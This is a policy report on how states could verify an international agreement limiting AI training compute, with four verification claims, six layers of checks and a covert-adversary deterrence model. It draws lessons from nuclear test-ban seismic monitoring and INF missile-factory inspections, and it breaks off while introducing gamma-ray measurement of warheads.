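# Technical measures for inspecting AI chips and data centers, prepared before an international agreement

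## What an inspection of AI hardware would have to show

In arms control, verification means checking that the parties to an agreement keep to it. For artificial intelligence, states would check one another's AI chips and data centers, the specialised computers and buildings on which advanced systems depend. No such agreement exists. The United States and China have so far agreed only to a dialogue on "super intelligence", as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), and the experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect it to lead to notice of incidents, not comprehensive AI governance. Researchers have already begun work on the checks, and much of their work now uses the same terms and divides the problem in the same way.

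### Chips, clusters and the work they do

An AI chip is a processor that does enormous numbers of simple multiplications and additions at once. NVIDIA's H100, a widely sold data-center chip, can in theory do about 2×10^15 low-precision operations a second. The chip sits on a board with its own fast memory. A server is an enclosure that holds several of these boards, commonly eight, along with ordinary processors and network cards. A rack is a cabinet, somewhat taller than a person, that holds a stack of servers. Cables between racks join hundreds or thousands of servers into a cluster that can work on a single job. A data center is the building that houses one or more clusters with their power supply and cooling. In this field, "compute" means the amount of calculation this equipment does or could do.

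Most jobs, or workloads, that AI chips run are either training or inference. A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them. During training, the chips process text or other data and adjust the weights slightly at every step. A large training run keeps thousands of chips constantly exchanging data for weeks or months and produces a file containing the final weights. Inference uses the finished model to answer prompts without changing the weights. It can be split into many short jobs that need little communication with one another.

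The same chips can run both training and inference, and an operator can switch a cluster from one to the other in software without a visitor in the server hall noticing. The boundary between the two is also blurred, because developers use inference to generate training data.

### Why inspectors would look at hardware

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, gives the usual reasons for basing verification on hardware. The compute needed for the most capable models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. The equipment is bulky enough for outsiders to find, and engineers can measure its capacity. A state can withhold chips, which is hard to do with data or algorithms that anyone can copy. One company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, so verification would need the cooperation of relatively few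 firms.

The other candidates look worse. Techniques for reading a model's inner workings cannot yet reliably prove anything about it to another party, as the board concedes. Tests of public products would miss whatever a state or company keeps for its own use. Electricity has too many other uses for its consumption to be a clear sign of AI activity, and a training dataset takes up so little space that it would be easy to hide.

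Inspecting hardware has its own weaknesses. Algorithms improve, so a given capability takes less compute each year, and a fixed limit on the number of operations gradually becomes less effective. Developers can also rent computing capacity in countries outside the agreement. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of mechanisms for such agreements, makes it a condition that the parties specify which chip types they will track, and leaves consumer graphics cards out of its own scope. A hundred high-end gaming cards have about the computing power of 33 H100s, so a rule that applied to tens of AI chips would also cover ordinary consumer equipment. Most proposals therefore focus on work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for months.

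### The Prover and the Verifier

Computer scientists call the party that must show its compliance the Prover, and the party that checks the claim the Verifier. The Verifier might be a rival government or an international inspectorate modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. If two rivals inspected each other directly, each would be both Prover and Verifier.

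The Verifier worries that the Prover is hiding a violation, while the Prover worries about theft, because model weights are a file and a rival who copies them gets the result of an enormous investment for almost nothing. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes the worst case for both. Each side is a government that colludes with all its domestic companies and has the best offensive hackers in the world. It also assumes that the Prover wants to break the rules in secret and that the Verifier wants to use inspections to steal weights, code and training data.

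The Verifier may also have secrets. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, gives the example of a test of whether a model knows about biological weapons, which may itself contain such knowledge. A Prover who sees the questions in advance can also prepare a model that passes the test but defeats its purpose.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes physical inspection as deployable today, with stronger precedent than any other mechanism. However, it is labour-intensive and cannot run continuously. A larger problem is that an inspector in a server hall can count machines but cannot see what they compute, and an inspector given access to the computations would learn the Prover's secrets. Harack proposes using software to inspect them instead. Both sides read the program beforehand, it runs on the private data, and it outputs only an agreed result, perhaps a yes or no. Some recent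 chips have a feature for this, called confidential computing, which Harack considers probably good enough for commercial models. He would not rely on it if the United States or China tried hard to break it.

### One rule and four claims

Suppose inspectors must verify an agreement between states that no party may carry out a training run of more than 10^26 operations without declaring it beforehand. The number is only an illustration. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a similar arrangement, in which developers notify their government or an international body before they train a highly capable model, and compute providers check for the notice before they grant access.

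Suppose also that one AI chip does 10^15 useful operations a second, about half the H100's theoretical rate. Reaching the limit would then take 10^11 chip-seconds, or roughly 1.16 million chip-days. Ten thousand chips would reach it in 116 days, while a thousand would need more than three years.

The Prover declares its large clusters and what each one did. The Verifier then has to establish four claims. If all four are true, no large use of compute broke the rule.

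1. **The declared work is what the Prover says it was.** Say the Prover reports a model with 500 billion weights, trained on 30 trillion tokens (fragments of words). A standard estimate is six operations per weight per token, which gives 9×10^25, just under the limit. The inspector has to rule out that the chips really went through 60 trillion tokens, or that a job on the list as inference was training.

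2. **The declared work has the properties that the rule requires.** An honest declaration can still describe a violation. Imagine two runs of 6×10^25 operations, the second of which starts from the weights that the first produced. Each is under the limit and together they are over it, so the inspector needs enough of a model's history to connect them, and the agreement needs a definition of "run" that settles the case. Under the sample rule this check is mostly addition. Under a rule that demanded safety tests, the inspector would have to run those tests on the model itself.

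3. **The declared clusters did no undeclared work.** A cluster of 20,000 chips has 1.8 million chip-days available in 90 days. If the declared jobs explain only 600,000 of them, the remaining 1.2 million would cover a secret run above the limit. The inspector has to find out whether those chips were idle or busy.

4. **No large cluster is missing from the declarations.** Here the inspector can ignore the odd stray server. What matters is whether someone has put ten thousand chips to work in a building that is not on the list, or in fifty small buildings with a network between them.

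Researchers label these subgoals 1.A, 1.B, 2.A and 2.B. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes to fingerprint all traffic in and out of a data center, and presents the result as raw evidence for 1.A and 1.B. The four subgoals adapt the IAEA's older division between checking that a state's declaration is correct and checking that it is complete.

The division is useful mainly because it shows where a regime is weakest. A Prover who means to cheat will choose the route with the lowest chance of detection, so a regime is about as strong as its weakest check. Thorough audits of declared sites achieve little if ten thousand chips can disappear between the factory and the data center. This rule can fail, however, because a Prover could do half of a forbidden run in the spare hours of a declared cluster and the other half in a hidden one. The parties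 can allow for this by designing each check to catch violations half as large.

Some agreements would require fewer checks. If an agreement only capped the number of AI chips each state may own, the Verifier would just have to look for hidden clusters, because the agreement would not restrict how the chips were used. To verify a promise to do a particular job, such as serving customers the model they paid for, the Verifier would only need to check that the work was declared accurately.

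Cankaya expects that knowing a model's total training compute, or the split between training and inference, will not be enough to stop covert development, because inspectors could learn little from these figures about compliance with the rules he thinks states might want. His examples are a requirement that only approved models run, even inside a company, and a ban on certain uses of approved models. The ban on uses is the hardest to check, and he reasons that a system able to detect forbidden uses of an approved model would also detect unapproved models and secret training. He therefore wants evidence that identifies every forward pass, meaning each passage of an input through a model, and he asks readers of the draft whether this is too ambitious. The sample rule demands far less and is among the easier rules to check, but a count of operations is a poor measure of whether a model is dangerous.

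### Six layers of verification

No single method looks reliable enough to carry an agreement between rivals, so researchers think in layers. A layer is a group of similar methods that could, between them, cover all four claims. There are six candidates:

- Security features inside the AI chips could keep a signed record of what each chip ran.
- Network taps, devices attached to the cables, could copy or fingerprint the data that machines exchange, for comparison with the declared jobs.
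- Power meters and other analog sensors could measure how hard the chips work, while trusted computers rerun samples of the declared jobs to see whether the results match.
- Whistleblower programs could give employees a protected way to report violations, perhaps with a reward.
- Interviews could bring out inconsistencies among employees who never meant to report anything.
- National intelligence agencies could keep looking for violations by their own means, with or without the Prover's consent.

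The technical layers depend on engineering that nobody has finished or tested under serious attack. The UN board found no consensus on whether hardware-based verification between states is even feasible. Optimists estimated that reaching production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists thought it was completely impossible.

The layers that rely on people could start much sooner, and they have some value because a large AI project is hard to keep secret. OpenAI's list of contributors to GPT-4 has 287 names, not counting anyone at Microsoft, and Google DeepMind's list for Gemini has 1,254. But a government could confine a secret run to a small, vetted and closely watched team, and the number of people who need to know will shrink as AI systems take over more of the engineering. The risk that someone might talk also strengthens the technical layers,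 since tampering with a chip or a sensor takes accomplices.

### The cheat who fears being caught

Few systems of checks could make every violation physically impossible for an opponent with a state's resources. Most current designs rest on a weaker assumption about the opponent, which comes from cryptography.

*Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2007) describes adversaries who are willing to cheat but do not want to be caught. Earlier theory had left them out, and cryptographers had mostly designed for two other kinds of opponent. A semi-honest adversary follows the procedure but tries to learn more than it should, and protection against it is efficient but weak. A malicious adversary will do anything, and the methods that guard against it give strong protection but are often too inefficient to use. Aumann and Lindell thought the covert adversary a fair picture of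 much business and political life, and they named diplomacy among their examples.

Under this definition, a procedure has a deterrence factor ε, above 0 and at most 1, if it detects any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε. In the basic construction, one party prepares two encrypted copies of a calculation, and the other picks one at random to open and check, then uses the remaining one. A party that rigs a copy is caught half the time, so ε is 1/2. With ten copies, ε rises to 9/10. In its weakest variant, the basic version requires only about twice as much work as a procedure that assumes semi-honest parties.

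Cankaya carries this over to AI agreements. Cheating does not pay, he argues, when the probability of detection multiplied by the cost of getting caught exceeds the expected gain:

p × C > G

To deter a state that would lose twice as much from being caught as it hoped to gain by cheating, the Verifier needs to catch slightly more than half of all attempts. Inspectors can expose a covert adversary by detecting any one of its attempts.

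The Verifier can detect a large violation by checking a small random sample of the Prover's work records. Suppose the Prover has handed over a hash of every record. A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes if the data change, so any later edit to a record would cause a mismatch. The Verifier then checks 1 percent of the records, chosen at random. A violation that touches one record has a 99 percent chance of escaping detection. If it touches 300 records, the chance that all of them escape is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent, and a training run above the sample limit could easily touch more records than that. The calculation assumes that checking a bad record always exposes the violation and that the chips did no unrecorded work. Much of the technical effort goes into making those assumptions true.

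The model has limits that matter for a treaty. Aumann and Lindell state that their guarantee makes cheating likely to be detected but does not prevent it from succeeding. Since p cannot exceed 1, no amount of inspection deters a state that would gain more from cheating than it would lose if discovered. A government that expected a secret run to put it permanently ahead of its rivals might accept certain discovery, provided that discovery came too late to prevent this. Cankaya notes that an attacker can rehearse in secret on a replica of the inspection equipment and try only the tricks that worked reliably there, although the real attempt would still have to get past every layer at once.

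A hash may fail to match because the Prover cheated, but also because a cosmic ray flipped a bit in memory or the checking software mishandled an unusual case. Cankaya expects such a system to screen millions of workloads a day. At two million checks, a fault rate of one in a million would produce two false alarms daily. If the Prover can plausibly blame a malfunction each time, getting caught carries less of a penalty and deterrence weakens. But the agreement will soon collapse if the Verifier treats every fault as a breach, and Cankaya cites the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence. He proposes that the two sides test the equipment until they know its ordinary errors, and agree in advance on a sequence of further disclosures that ends with a finding of either malfunction or malice.

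## Seismic monitoring of nuclear tests: instruments developed before the treaty

Negotiators working on a nuclear test ban in 1958 faced the problem of false alarms. An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, and thousands of earthquakes a year are strong enough to be mistaken for one. When the talks began, seismologists had recordings of only one contained underground test. By the time the United Nations adopted a comprehensive ban 38 years later, in 1996, an international seismic network had been on trial for twenty months. This is a rough precedent for building inspection equipment for AI chips before any treaty exists.

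### A network designed around one explosion

In the mid-1950s the United States wanted a system of controls before it would sign a test ban, and the Soviet Union wanted the ban first. In April 1958 President Eisenhower proposed that scientists work out the monitoring before the diplomats met. Khrushchev replied that a test ban was a political question, but then agreed. According to Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, the Soviet Union saw the scientists' meeting as a formality on the way to a treaty, while the United States wanted to find out whether a treaty was feasible.

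The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. The scientists had little trouble working out how to detect tests in the air or the sea, because these leave radioactive debris or make sounds that travel far. Their only data on underground tests came from Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton explosion (equal to 1,700 tons of TNT) in Nevada the year before.

The one accepted way to tell an explosion from an earthquake was the "first motion" method. An explosion pushes outward on all sides, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, some stations should record a first movement down. The method worked only where the first movement stood out from the background noise, so the smaller the explosions the parties wanted to identify, the more stations they needed. It also required recordings that nobody had tampered with. Western experts pointed out that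 at most stations, switching a few wires would turn an upward movement into a downward one, and they refused to rely on stations run by the country under suspicion.

The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts and thought existing earthquake stations were good enough to monitor underground tests. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 percent of events equivalent to one kiloton or more would take about 650 stations. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismographs, and ten ships. He expected this network to identify 90 percent of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the unidentified events, which the Soviets estimated at 20 a year and the Americans at 100.

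Both sides recommended Penney's network to their governments but left open who could order an inspection. The West wanted every suspicious event to trigger one, and the Soviets wanted a commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member.

### The findings come apart

The figures changed within months, after the United States fired several more underground shots in October 1958 in the Hardtack II series. In January 1959, U.S. negotiators told the Soviets that Penney's network would reach 90 percent only at about 20 kilotons. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, James Fisk, who had led the American scientists in Geneva, warned senior officials that the new figures were better than those from Rainier but still very uncertain, and that more tests might change them again.

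A second group of experts met in November and December 1959 to go over the data. They quarrelled about almost everything, including the make of seismograph, as the historian Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, recounts. The most consequential disagreement was over how to convert the yield of an explosion, Y, in kilotons, into a seismic magnitude, M, which is a logarithmic measure of the strength of the waves:

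American fit: M = 3.65 + log Y

Soviet fit: M = 4.2 + (2/3) log Y

For a one-kiloton explosion, the two fits give magnitudes of 3.65 and 4.2. Weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones, so this difference of about half a unit greatly changed the number of possible false alarms. In 1958 the experts assumed that 10,000 earthquakes a year were stronger than a one-kiloton explosion. The Americans later counted 25,000, and the Soviets' final figure was 3,000.

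Much of the gap came from decisions about which readings to keep. In a "shadow zone" some 1,000 to 2,000 kilometers from a source, a layer deep in the Earth spreads the waves out and weakens them. The Soviets left readings from this zone out of their averages, while the Americans included them. For the explosion known as Blanca, the Soviet average was 5.1 and the American average was 4.8.

Barth found that every scientist took his own country's side, although the American delegation included both supporters and opponents of a ban. He found no instructions telling the Americans to stress disagreement and no evidence that the Soviets argued in bad faith. With so little data, a competent seismologist could honestly hold either view. Anyone who announces a detection rate for AI inspection equipment after one pilot will be in much the same position as the experts of 1958.

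The Americans also brought a new theory about cheating. Physicists at the RAND Corporation had worked out that if a bomb goes off in a large enough underground cavity, the surrounding rock springs back instead of crushing. This effect, which became known as decoupling, shrinks the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. A 300-kiloton explosion, about twenty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, could look like one kiloton. Albert Latter, who opposed a test ban, and Hans Bethe, who supported one, presented the theory together. The Soviets asked why a country that wanted a treaty was spending money on ways to evade it.

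Later work made decoupling look less alarming. A US panel judged a tenfold reduction more realistic, and experiments with chemical explosives in 1960 confirmed the effect but at less than the full factor of 300. Preparing a cavity also proved difficult. In 1962 American engineers planned one for a 100-ton shot and expected it to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that and had not started on the cavity, even though they did not need to hide the work, as a country violating a test ban would.

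The official estimates in 1959 of how many earthquakes could be mistaken for nuclear explosions were far too high. Carl Romney, a seismologist for the US Air Force, told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s seismologists knew that the number was close to zero. Richards and Zavales trace the error to several estimates that erred in the same direction. Romney assumed 20,000 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more, but the later figure is about 7,500. He thought a dense network could detect events reliably only down to magnitude 4 or 4.5, but 3 to 3.5 was achievable. He also underestimated how strong a signal an explosion of a given size produces.

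### Project Vela

The United States responded immediately by funding better seismology. A panel under Lloyd Berkner met in January 1959 to find ways to improve the Geneva network without adding manned posts, a restriction set out in the U.S. State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement*. The panel proposed a hundred seismometers at each post instead of ten, unmanned stations in earthquake regions, and modern instruments for 100 to 200 existing stations. National support for American seismology had been about $0.7 million a year. The panel outlined improvements costing about $18 million a year, and the government provided the money.

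The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency ran Vela Uniform, the seismic part of the program, and by 1970 it had spent about $450 million, according to Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*. The program set up a network of 125 standard stations in more than 60 countries. It also developed the seismic array, a group of seismometers whose recordings a computer shifts slightly in time and adds together, so that the signal grows while random noise largely cancels. The largest array, in Montana, had 525 sensors spread over 200 kilometers.

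Early results were mixed. In December 1961 the United States set off a three-kiloton explosion in a salt formation in New Mexico, in a test called Gnome. Stations as far away as Japan and Sweden detected it, and its signals were stronger than those from a five-kiloton shot in Nevada, which was good news for monitoring. But seismologists miscalculated its location by so much that, under the inspection rules Moscow had proposed, the actual site would have been outside the area open to inspectors. They also calculated its depth as about 130 kilometers instead of 350 meters, so it would have counted as an earthquake. Seismologists could correct for differences in the Earth's crust only where they had already measured them.

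Vela changed the American position. In March 1962, Washington saw no reason to drop its demand for international control, because US and British experts had found no significant improvement in what national systems could detect, according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation to the Eighteen-Nation* conference. That summer, better records lowered the estimated number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40. In August, the United States said it would accept fewer than the 12 to 20 inspections a year it had asked for.

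The United States had given up an earlier plan to ban underground tests only above magnitude 4.75. Moscow had accepted that plan in 1960 on condition that both sides suspend smaller tests too. American experts then thought magnitude 4.75 corresponded to about 20 kilotons. They later found that it corresponded to about 10 kilotons in Nevada and only 2.5 at the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, where the rock carries seismic waves better. Because the limit was set in seismic magnitude rather than explosive yield, it would have allowed tests four times as large in Nevada as in Kazakhstan.

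### Three inspections or seven

After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 the two sides came closer. Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Kennedy asked for eight to ten. By early 1963 the difference was three against seven, as an article in War on the Rocks recalls. (The same pair of numbers turns up in that winter's talks about automatic seismic stations, of which the Americans thought seven might do and the Soviets would take three.)

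The article treats both figures, which no seismologist had calculated, as political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept. Simple arithmetic supports this. American officials expected 10 to 15 unidentified events of magnitude 4.75 or more in the Soviet Union each year. If inspectors chose among them at random, a secret test of that size would have had a roughly 47 to 70 percent chance of being inspected with seven visits, and a 20 to 30 percent chance with three. Either number might have been enough to deter a government that greatly feared exposure, provided that the inspectors could find the evidence once they arrived, but seismologists could not determine how much Moscow feared it.

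Even if the two governments had agreed on the number of inspections, the comprehensive ban might still have failed. Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate and wanted more, and Richards and Zavales doubt that there was enough support in Congress. In July 1963 the two governments settled for a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests and had no verification system, because each state could watch for the other kinds on its own. Over the next three decades six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

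That June, James Brune and two colleagues published the method the negotiators had lacked. They found that most earthquakes produced surface waves, which travel along the Earth's surface, five to ten times larger than those from any explosion whose other seismic waves were the same size. By the late 1960s, this comparison worked down to about magnitude 4.5. Nine-tenths of events that size or larger were earthquakes too deep or too far out at sea to be secret tests, and the comparison could identify the rest. A ban with the magnitude 4.75 threshold discussed in 1960 would have been verifiable, though the network needed more stations in Europe and Asia. Seismologists made most of this progress while monitoring other countries' weapons tests, long after the talks had turned to other subjects.

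### Rehearsing a treaty that did not exist

In 1976 Sweden proposed that the Geneva disarmament conference set up a standing body of seismologists, and on 22 July the conference created the Group of Scientific Experts. The group had a political mandate but no treaty to support. Its first report, in March 1978, described a network of more than fifty stations that would exchange data through the weather services' telecommunication system and send them to international data centers. Every station would routinely report a few measurements of each signal, such as arrival time and strength, and would supply the full recording only on request, for events that looked suspicious.

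The group then tried out the design in 1984 and 1991, and began a full-scale trial on 1 January 1995. In the second year of that trial, 43 primary and 87 auxiliary stations were supplying data, according to a progress report to the Conference on Disarmament.

Seismic instruments improved before the treaty, partly because diplomats had a use for them. American, British and Soviet negotiators discussed a comprehensive test ban from 1976 to 1979, and their idea of placing stations inside each other's countries prompted Norwegian seismologists to try a small array of sensors, a few kilometers across, starting with six in 1979. Until then, locating a nearby event had required several stations around it. The small array could locate one alone and automatically, typically to within about 30 kilometers of the position given by the whole Nordic network, which was itself uncertain by 10 to 30 kilometers.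 The treaty's monitoring system later included arrays of this type.

In 1974 the two superpowers agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but they later disagreed about whether the Soviets were complying. Hot rock under Nevada weakens seismic waves, so a formula based on Nevada tests overestimates the size of explosions elsewhere. For an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska, it gave an estimate of 300 kilotons. The treaty provided for an exchange of data that would have helped correct the formula, but only after ratification. The Senate delayed ratification until 1990, partly because some senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately.

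In the Joint Verification Experiment of August and September 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure an explosion at its test site. The visitors used hydrodynamic methods, which estimate yield from how the shock wave spreads through the rock close to the bomb. The Soviet shot was also recorded at four seismic stations within 750 kilometers, and *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion of the Joint Verification Experiment* (Priestley, Walter and colleagues, 1990) uses those recordings to estimate its yield at 118 kilotons. The experiment gave American scientists one Soviet explosion that their own side had measured at the test site.

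Talks on a comprehensive treaty opened in January 1994 under a mandate, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, that directed negotiators to take the expert group's work into account. Ringdal (1996) described seismology as the most developed of the four technologies under discussion, largely because of that work. The other three detect sound in the air, sound in the oceans, and radioactivity in the air. The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. Its seismic network has 50 primary stations, which send data continuously, and 120 auxiliary stations, which send data on request. When complete, the primary network should detect events down to about magnitude 3.25 in Eurasia and North America. That is better than experts in 1960 expected from all 170 stations of the Geneva design.

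The treaty has still not entered into force, because some of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so. The monitoring network operates anyway, and it detected all six North Korean nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017.

### Instruments or politics

Ringdal and colleagues argue that technology mattered. They say the 1963 treaty left out underground tests because there was not yet a satisfactory scientific way to verify a ban on them, and that negotiators in the 1990s relied heavily on the expert group's results. They are hardly neutral, since all three worked at the Norwegian institute that built the small arrays, and Ringdal was the expert group's scientific secretary throughout its existence. But the record supports them, since better earthquake data led the United States to demand fewer inspections in 1962.

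*The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) makes the opposite case. It concludes that several US administrations did not want to stop developing new warheads, and that opponents of a ban presented ordinary measurement uncertainty as a fatal flaw. Its best evidence is the 150-kiloton limit. The US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but the Secretary of Defense insisted on at least 150. Seismologists could have monitored any of the three. In 1985 the Soviet Union stopped testing and offered to make the halt permanent if the United States joined, but the Reagan administration declined. Paine worked for an advocacy group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, and the article is openly partisan, but the dates are hard to dispute. By the end of the 1960s, seismologists could verify the ban discussed in 1960, but governments took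 another quarter of a century to agree on one.

The changes around 1990 were mainly political and had little to do with seismometers. Accidental releases of radioactivity set off a Soviet protest movement against testing, and the Soviet Union collapsed. Moscow and then Paris suspended their tests, and in 1992 Congress imposed a moratorium on American ones. Even Ringdal and colleagues write of a "window of political opportunity". In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) scored the strength of verification in 31 arms control agreements and attributed the outliers more to the politics of the negotiations than to the danger of the weapons. Their study is only weak support for the political explanation, because it came out of a two-day research sprint and uses weights that the researchers chose themselves.

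On this evidence, better instruments did not bring about the agreement, but they probably made it quicker to conclude once governments wanted it, since negotiators in 1994 could argue about a working network instead of one designed from data on a single explosion. It is impossible to say how much time this saved without a similar treaty, negotiated with no existing network, for comparison. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) similarly recommends building an incomplete verification system for AI early, with gaps that states can close quickly if the political will appears. The seismic history supports that advice, though it gives little reason to think that the equipment would create the will.

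Seismologists also had advantages that AI inspectors would lack. They could test their instruments on earthquakes every day, and more than 1,500 nuclear explosions gave them examples of the signals they were looking for. Most important, a station thousands of kilometers away could detect a test without anyone entering the country, and its recordings revealed little about how the bomb worked. Nobody can tell from that distance whether a cluster of AI chips is training a prohibited model, so inspectors have to put equipment inside the data center, close to information the operator wants to keep secret.

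## Missile-factory and warhead inspections: equipment both sides could accept

In the summer of 1988, American inspectors moved in beside the gate of a Soviet missile factory, and Soviet inspectors began monitoring a rocket-motor plant in Utah. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed the previous December, banned the two countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of about 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Each side could keep up to 30 resident inspectors at one of the other's plants, according to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections* notes that neither country had accepted round-the-clock foreign inspection of an arms plant before. Nearly every right that one side claimed also went to the other.

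The plant at Magna, Utah, had stopped making motors for the banned Pershing II missile in 1987. Votkinsk, in the Urals, was the harder case because it had assembled the banned SS-20 and still made the SS-25, a permitted intercontinental missile of very similar design. Missiles left the plant in closed canisters inside railcars. The Americans had to make sure that a canister declared as an SS-25 did not contain an SS-20, but the Soviets did not want them to learn how the SS-25 was built.

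### What the inspectors could measure

Most of the checks concerned size. At Votkinsk, railcars shorter than 14 meters could leave without inspection. If a longer one was said to hold no missile, the inspectors could look inside. If it held one, they measured the canister. At Magna, where 400 to 500 vehicles came and went each week, the Soviet inspectors were interested only in those that could carry an object at least 3.25 meters long and 1.02 meters across. For the first year they worked mainly by eye, with a measuring tape and a fixed rod.

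Even such simple tools needed approval. The *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, which the two governments signed on 21 December 1989, lists the equipment by make and model, down to the lens brush for a Polaroid camera. The host examined everything on arrival and could bar any item it thought capable of doing something unconnected with the inspection. The inspectors could object, but if the host remained unconvinced, they could not take the item to the site.

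The memorandum dealt with many suspicions by limiting what the equipment could physically do. Inspectors patrolling the fence had to carry radios that lacked the components to operate on a second frequency, and the host could examine the radios at any time. Before the inspectors weighed anything, the host could test their scales with its own reference load. The inspectors also had to hand over drawings and manuals before installing a device.

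### An X-ray of the edges

Inspectors could not tell from outside measurements which missile was in a canister, so the Americans wanted to use CargoScan, an X-ray machine big enough to scan a railcar. A complete image would have shown the inside of a solid-fuel rocket motor, but the inspectors needed only the length and diameter of the missile's second stage.

The memorandum restricts the X-ray image to two strips along the missile, which lies on its side in the railcar. One strip runs from 69.5 centimeters above the missile's center line to the top of the canister, and the other covers the same area below. The X-rays never image the 139-centimeter band in between. Lengthwise, the strips cover the 307-centimeter cylindrical part of the second stage, plus 25 centimeters at one end and 7 at the other. That was enough to show the casing's edges and where its ends begin to curve, so the inspectors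 could work out the two dimensions. At the planned speed of 18 centimeters a second, the permitted section passed the beam in about 19 seconds.

Both sides monitored the boundaries of the irradiated zone, so the Soviets did not have to trust the machine's settings. The two sides had three months after installation to test two types of radiation sensor for this, and could use both if they could not agree on one.

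At Magna the two governments chose a cruder method. Soviet inspectors could view and measure every large motor stage, and in return they installed no X-ray machine. If the Soviet Union later decided to install one, the machine's resolution could be no finer than 10 millimeters, and the Soviets would first have to explain which features prevented it from imaging the excluded parts.

### The scanner dispute of March 1990

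The governments settled these details two years after signing the treaty and eighteen months after inspections began, although they had started discussing the equipment early. In April 1988 a Soviet delegation examined a full-scale model of the scanner in Albuquerque. The Americans did not finish installing the scanner until January 1990, and declared it ready in February. The Soviets disagreed, raising questions about the storage of magnetic tapes, operating procedures and X-ray safety. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990), they also objected that some technical features did not exactly match the memorandum, and they wanted to be sure that the machine recorded only what was needed to measure the missile's dimensions.

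On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out of the factory. The Americans asked for a scan, the Soviets refused, and the two sides moved the railcar into a nearby building and watched it together. Justin Lifflander, one of the American inspectors, recalls in *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (The Moscow Times, 2015) that the Soviets also worried about how the X-rays might affect the solid fuel. The factory faced fines for late delivery, which by its own count had reached $27,000.

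On 9 March the Americans asked the Soviets to open the canister, as the treaty allowed. By flashlight they counted three stages, which is the number in an SS-25; an SS-20 has two. That railcar and two more then left without being scanned, over American objections. Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister. American and Soviet experts spent five days at the plant and agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without reducing what the scanner could legitimately measure. The scanner was in use by the end of the month. The United States classified the incident as an "ambiguity" rather than a violation.

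The crisis stayed small partly because the treaty gave inspectors another way to find out what was in the canister while the engineers argued about the scanner. It also helped that in early 1990 both governments wanted the treaty to work. A Soviet government that wanted to stall could have kept raising the same objections about tapes and safety. UNIDIR's *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019) concludes that technical fixes work best when both parties want to avoid a political dispute, and that commitment to arms control usually matters more than the technical merits.

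Monitoring at both plants ended on 31 May 2001, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. By then the START treaty on long-range missiles had adopted the same kind of gate inspection. According to Baker, the strongest nuclear inspection systems all followed weaker ones, and the two superpowers tried inspections on intermediate-range missiles before accepting them for the more important long-range ones.

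### Telling missiles apart by their neutrons

At missile bases, the Americans could also distinguish the SS-25 from the SS-20 by measuring the neutrons their warheads emitted. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so the two missiles produced different neutron patterns outside their canisters.

To get reference readings, the Soviets first presented nine canisters of each type, and the Americans chose two of each. Soviet staff measured the neutrons at 57 or more points on a grid below each canister while the Americans watched. The Americans then picked one canister of each type to be opened, to confirm that the right missile was inside. In later inspections, the inspectors took readings at up to ten of the grid points and up to four more along the top. The missile passed if every reading was within 50 percent of the SS-25 reference; otherwise, the Soviets had to open the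 canister. The inspectors also picked one canister at each site to be opened regardless of the readings.

Both sides signed and kept the reference readings, because a coarse neutron count reveals little about a warhead's design. The count also proves little about the warhead, so verifying the dismantling of warheads, and not only of the missiles that carry them, would require a more revealing measurement. The host could not settle doubts by opening the weapon.

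### Measuring a secret and showing only the result

Plutonium and uranium emit gamma rays at characteristic energies. A good detector can sort these rays into a spectrum that identifies the isotopes present and gives clues to the amount of material and what surrounds it. Governments keep the spectra of their warheads secret because an expert could infer parts of the design from them.

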